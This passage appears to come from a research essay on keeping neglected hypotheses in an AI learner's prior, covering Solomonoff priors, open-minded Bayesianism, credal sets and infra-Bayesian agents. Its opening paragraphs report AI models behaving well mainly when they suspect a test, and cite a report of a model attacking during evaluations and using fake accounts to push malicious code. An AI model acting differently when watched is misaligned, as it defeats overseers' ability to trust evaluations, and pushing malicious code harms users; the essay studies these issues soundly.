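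Good behaviour is ambiguous too, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test held out of training, which supports the training explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently separate the two explanations.

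The problem may be growing. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity both indicated awareness of a test and appeared to influence a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

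That information could considerably change the conclusion of a test. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no attack in the institute's 300 runs. If the runs were independent and the model behaved as it would in ordinary use, this would rule out an attack rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 270 of the runs, and would have behaved well in those whatever its usual conduct, only the other 30 would be informative, and they would rule out only rates above about 10%.

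## Ways to keep neglected hypotheses within reach

Many safeguards for exploration and oversight fail if the true hypothesis has no prior weight. To prevent this, a designer could include every hypothesis from the start, add new ones as people think of them, or use hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed.

### A prior over every program

If some computer program can simulate the process that produces the data, a prior that gives weight to every program cannot leave out the truth. The Solomonoff prior, built from random coin flips, is such a prior. If the shortest program for a hypothesis h is K bits long, the flips have a probability of 2^(−K) of spelling it out, and the program can use later flips as its source of randomness. The prior M therefore gives any sequence of observations x a probability of

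M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × h(x)

This property, called dominance, limits the learner's extra log loss relative to h to K bits in total.

Demski and Garrabrant say this learner does not necessarily assume that the world is computable, because the limit on its loss relative to every computable predictor holds whatever produces the data. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, quotes the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy as saying that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The two views are compatible if Demski and Garrabrant are talking about forecasts and Kosoy is talking about everything else an agent needs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without a grain of truth, a learner with low log loss may still be wrong about hidden causes. The known optimality results for the actions of AIXI, which uses this prior, also assume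 that the prior includes the truth.

A more serious problem is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, because no general method can determine which programs ever output the observed data. Any prior that a computer can calculate leaves something out. For any computable predictor of binary digits, a short program can run the predictor and always output the digit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor gives each digit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per digit forever. Its total loss would have a limit if it had given that program any prior weight, so it must have given it none.

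Such a sequence could arise naturally in a world that contains other agents. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. An agent inside the world also has to model itself, and a complete model would be as big as the agent. AIXI avoids this problem only because it is outside its environment and far larger than the environment.

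Reflective oracles are a theoretical way around the problem of self-reference. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. This lets agents give positive prior weight to each other's actual behaviour, but they still need unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant call this a very general solution to the grain of truth problem in games. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider the problem still open, because no one has yet found a general and natural class of strategies that includes one that learns to do well against all the others.

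The universal prior is a useful ideal, and the safety proof for Golden Handcuffs relies on it. But any learner that can run on a real computer will have a narrower prior, so it needs a way to handle hypotheses it did not start with.

### Adding hypotheses when people think of them

Wenmackers and Romeijn have the learner reserve some prior weight for a catch-all, which covers hypotheses nobody has formulated yet. When somebody formulates a new hypothesis, the learner moves part of this reserve to it and calculates how well it fits the old data. The odds between the existing hypotheses stay the same. In their food-safety example, if the inspector gives contaminated test strips the same prior as each of her original hypotheses, the five positive tests make contamination 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

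Adding new hypotheses helps only if someone proposes the true one and later additions do not outweigh it. If the additions eventually stop, the usual guarantee of convergence applies from then on. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that if the additions never stop, false hypotheses written to fit the existing data can keep distorting the forecasts, even after the true one has been added.

Suppose a coin is fair and the learner already considers the fair-coin hypothesis. After 30 flips, somebody proposes a new hypothesis that assigns a probability of 1 to those exact results and 90% to heads on the next flip. The fair-coin hypothesis assigned the same results a probability of about one in a billion. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis is now favored by about 1,000 to 1, so the learner forecasts heads at about 90%. Further flips will discredit the new hypothesis, but by then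 somebody may have proposed another. Limiting the total prior reserved for new hypotheses does not prevent this. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's example, each new hypothesis gets half the prior of the one before, but waiting slightly longer to propose it provides enough extra data to offset the smaller prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose forward-looking open-minded Bayesianism, which gives a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. The learner treats the hypothesis as having predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did, so its posterior on entry equals its prior. Once the learner's hypotheses include the true one, its forecasts for the next observation converge on the correct probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that forecasts about the whole infinite future also converge, but have not proved it.

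But this rule also ignores genuine evidence. If the inspector adds contamination with a prior of 1%, the original method raises it to about 98% because of the five positive tests, while the forward-looking method leaves it at 1%. She would then need three more positive dishes to raise it to 56%. Testing more dishes is easy in a restaurant, but if the old evidence was three burst valves, nobody would want to collect it again. It is better to look for a new kind of evidence, such as the result of trying a strip on something known to be clean.

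### Expecting to be surprised

Neither method determines when an agent should look for new hypotheses. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun will not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as the tribe predicted, so the tribe never has a reason to doubt its model. By contrast, a colonial governor who pays for dead cobras soon discovers his mistake, because people breed cobras to collect the bounty and the snake population grows.

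Their model allows an agent to suspect that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. For each action, the agent has a probability ξ of seeing something that none of its models can explain. It also has a value v\*, its best guess at what such a discovery would be worth. The value of an action is then

ξv\* + (1 − ξ) × (value according to the agent's known models)

Suppose the tribe values a morning with prayer at 9 and expects a morning without prayer to be worth 0. If it sees a 5% chance that skipping prayer leads to a surprise, and values a surprise at v\* = 200, then skipping is worth 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the tribe will try it. (This simplified calculation considers only one morning.) A negative v\* would make the tribe cautious instead, which is more appropriate when the surprise might be something like a burst valve.

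This approach avoids having to specify a likelihood for the unknown, but the agent's behaviour depends on ξ and v\*, which the model does not determine. The agent also needs new beliefs after a surprise. In both examples, Halpern and colleagues give the agent fallback beliefs that contain the truth, but a real agent might have no such fallback.

### Hypotheses with gaps

A hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. The robot's hypothesis could be that the valve's burst rate is always between 0.1% and 5%, but may vary in any way within that range from one use to the next. This belief is a credal set, a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. The agent finds each plan's lowest expected value across the distributions in the set, then chooses the plan for which that value is highest. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of Kosoy's research programme, develops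 this idea into a method of learning and acting.

Gelb explains the motivation with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. An opponent called Omega asks one of them. The player wins $1.10 for a correct answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. Omega can foresee both the true answers and the player's.

Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, has a single probability distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that it does not depend on how he will answer. Whichever question Omega asks, at least one of the two replies has a probability of at least one half of being correct. Bob therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he accepts the bet.

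| True answers | Probability | Question Omega asks | Bob's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | The second | −$1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | The first | −$1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | −$1 |

He loses an average of $0.475 per round (1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475). Any other pair of answers would lose the same amount. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. For any pair of answers, the worst case is a loss of $0.475, while declining always yields zero, so she declines.

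The example requires Omega to have very strong foresight. If a player could choose each answer by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, half the answers would be right whichever question Omega asked, and the bet would be worth $0.05. Bob could also protect himself by giving some prior weight to the hypothesis that Omega chooses questions he will get wrong. With a prior of one in a million, he would stop betting after about 90 rounds on average, having lost about $42. Gelb thinks such a hypothesis assumes an odd causal structure. So Bob loses money because he excluded this hypothesis, and Ingrid's advantage is that she is protected without having to work out what Omega is doing.

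### Learning with credal sets

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study learning by an agent with many hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set (a set of probability distributions over outcomes) to every action. In each round, the environment can choose any distribution from the true hypothesis's set, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. The agent's regret is how much less total reward it earns than it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. They prove that, in some important cases, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

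This makes the grain of truth condition much easier to meet. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict objects fairly precisely but has only a range of probabilities for what people will do. Its hypothesis can be true without explaining human behaviour. The condition can still fail, though. If every hypothesis puts the burst rate of a valve below 1%, a valve that bursts on one use in five is excluded.

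A commenter on Gelb's essay asked whether a learner needs to simulate the world to learn about it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are extremely hard to calculate for large networks. But a learner can easily tell which function it has by submitting a network of n points in which every pair is connected, since the first function returns n and the second returns 1. The commenter argued that learning depends on the complexity of the whole hypothesis class, not of the individual hypotheses.

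The reply accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial because, outside contrived cases, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. It is very implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but an agent may not need an exact description. A rough hypothesis can be enough if it is accurate about what affects the agent's decisions, and a credal set can express such a hypothesis without false precision.

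Learning with credal sets can also be computationally hard. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for reinforcement learning is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a special case, in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. A simplified version of their learner starts with a narrow guess about which outcomes are possible and widens it when averaged observations fall outside it. The learner need not discover possible outcomes that the environment never produces. Several small generalisations of the special case are NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can solve every instance efficiently.

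### Does planning for the worst make an agent too cautious?

An agent that always plans for the worst case may miss good opportunities. Appel and Kosoy partly address this problem by pointing out that several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose one true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.4, and a more detailed one, also true, guarantees 0.7. An agent with low regret against both will eventually average about 0.7 or more. In the long run, it is therefore only as cautious as its most favourable true hypothesis requires. The guarantee does not cover survival in the early rounds, which matters if the first burst is fatal.

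In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured how much reward it lost by being cautious. The agent repeatedly chose between two options, one with a 70% chance of paying 1 and the other with a 30% chance. In a "risky" world, the better-paying option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned none and planned for whichever kind of world was worse.

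| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on "risky" | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on "risky" | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

The reported regrets imply that the trap caused a loss on about 1% of choices, and that the loss averaged 10 per choice overall. The Bayesian agent with a 1% prior on "risky" therefore expected to lose only 0.1 per choice to the trap, less than the 0.4 it gained from the better option. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's, and equal to the loss from choosing the poorer option 99 times.

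The experiment shows that planning for the worst case can protect an agent that would otherwise give a danger too low a prior. It does not test what happens when the danger is missing from an agent's hypotheses, because the researchers gave every agent the "risky" hypothesis. The Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage came entirely from not having to choose a prior.

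In another test, the success rates could change every round, between 30% and 70% for one option and between 40% and 80% for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, and would have done so even if the first kept succeeding more often. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary might be making the first option look attractive. But Appel and Kosoy's reply to the charge that such agents are too cautious depends on the agent having a more precise hypothesis to learn, and this agent had none.

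### What open-mindedness costs

Keeping more hypotheses has little effect on ordinary forecasts. Moving 1% of a learner's prior weight from its existing hypotheses to new ones adds at most about 0.01 nats to its total log loss. The main drawback is that the new hypotheses have to share that 1%. If a million of them divide it equally, each gets a prior of 10⁻⁸. If "faulty" is one of them, the robot needs about 21 uses on average to reach even odds, compared with five if "faulty" had the whole 1%. When the first burst is fatal, a prior of 10⁻⁸ is too small to affect the robot's decision, so somebody has to decide which dangers deserve a larger share.

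Improbable hypotheses can also have too much influence. Suppose using the valve is worth 1, but the robot assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to a hypothesis in which using it causes a loss of 10¹². The expected loss is 1,000, so the robot will never use the valve, even though the hypothesis is almost certainly false by its own estimate. A universal prior makes this worse because describing a loss of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only slightly more bits than describing a loss of 10¹⁰, so possible losses can grow much faster than their probabilities shrink. Limiting the size of rewards and losses prevents this. Golden Handcuffs, for example, sets the lowest possible reward at −L. Under a worst-case rule, the probability of a far-fetched danger makes no difference once the danger is in the set of hypotheses considered, so the choice of set is critical.

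Giving neglected hypotheses a positive prior also makes a robot easier to deceive. Fake burst reports can persuade it that "faulty" is true, unless it also considers the hypothesis that someone is faking them. If the forgery hypothesis has a prior of one in 100,000 and predicts the same reports, the probability of "faulty" cannot rise above about 9%, however many reports arrive. The same limit applies when the reports are true. In that case, as with Gemini and the news, the robot needs evidence that a forger could not easily produce.

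### From theory to trained models

Most of these proposals are still mathematical theories with worked examples. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first proof of concept for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, but it used a short list of hypotheses and no neural network. They leave larger hypothesis classes and neural networks to future work.

For trained networks, the best evidence comes from changing the training data. Goddard and colleagues' transformers succeeded on regressions left out of training, which is encouraging because nobody had to identify the missing tasks in advance. When Google DeepMind removed Gemini's date confusion, the researchers already knew which belief they wanted to correct, so the fix was closer to adding a particular hypothesis.
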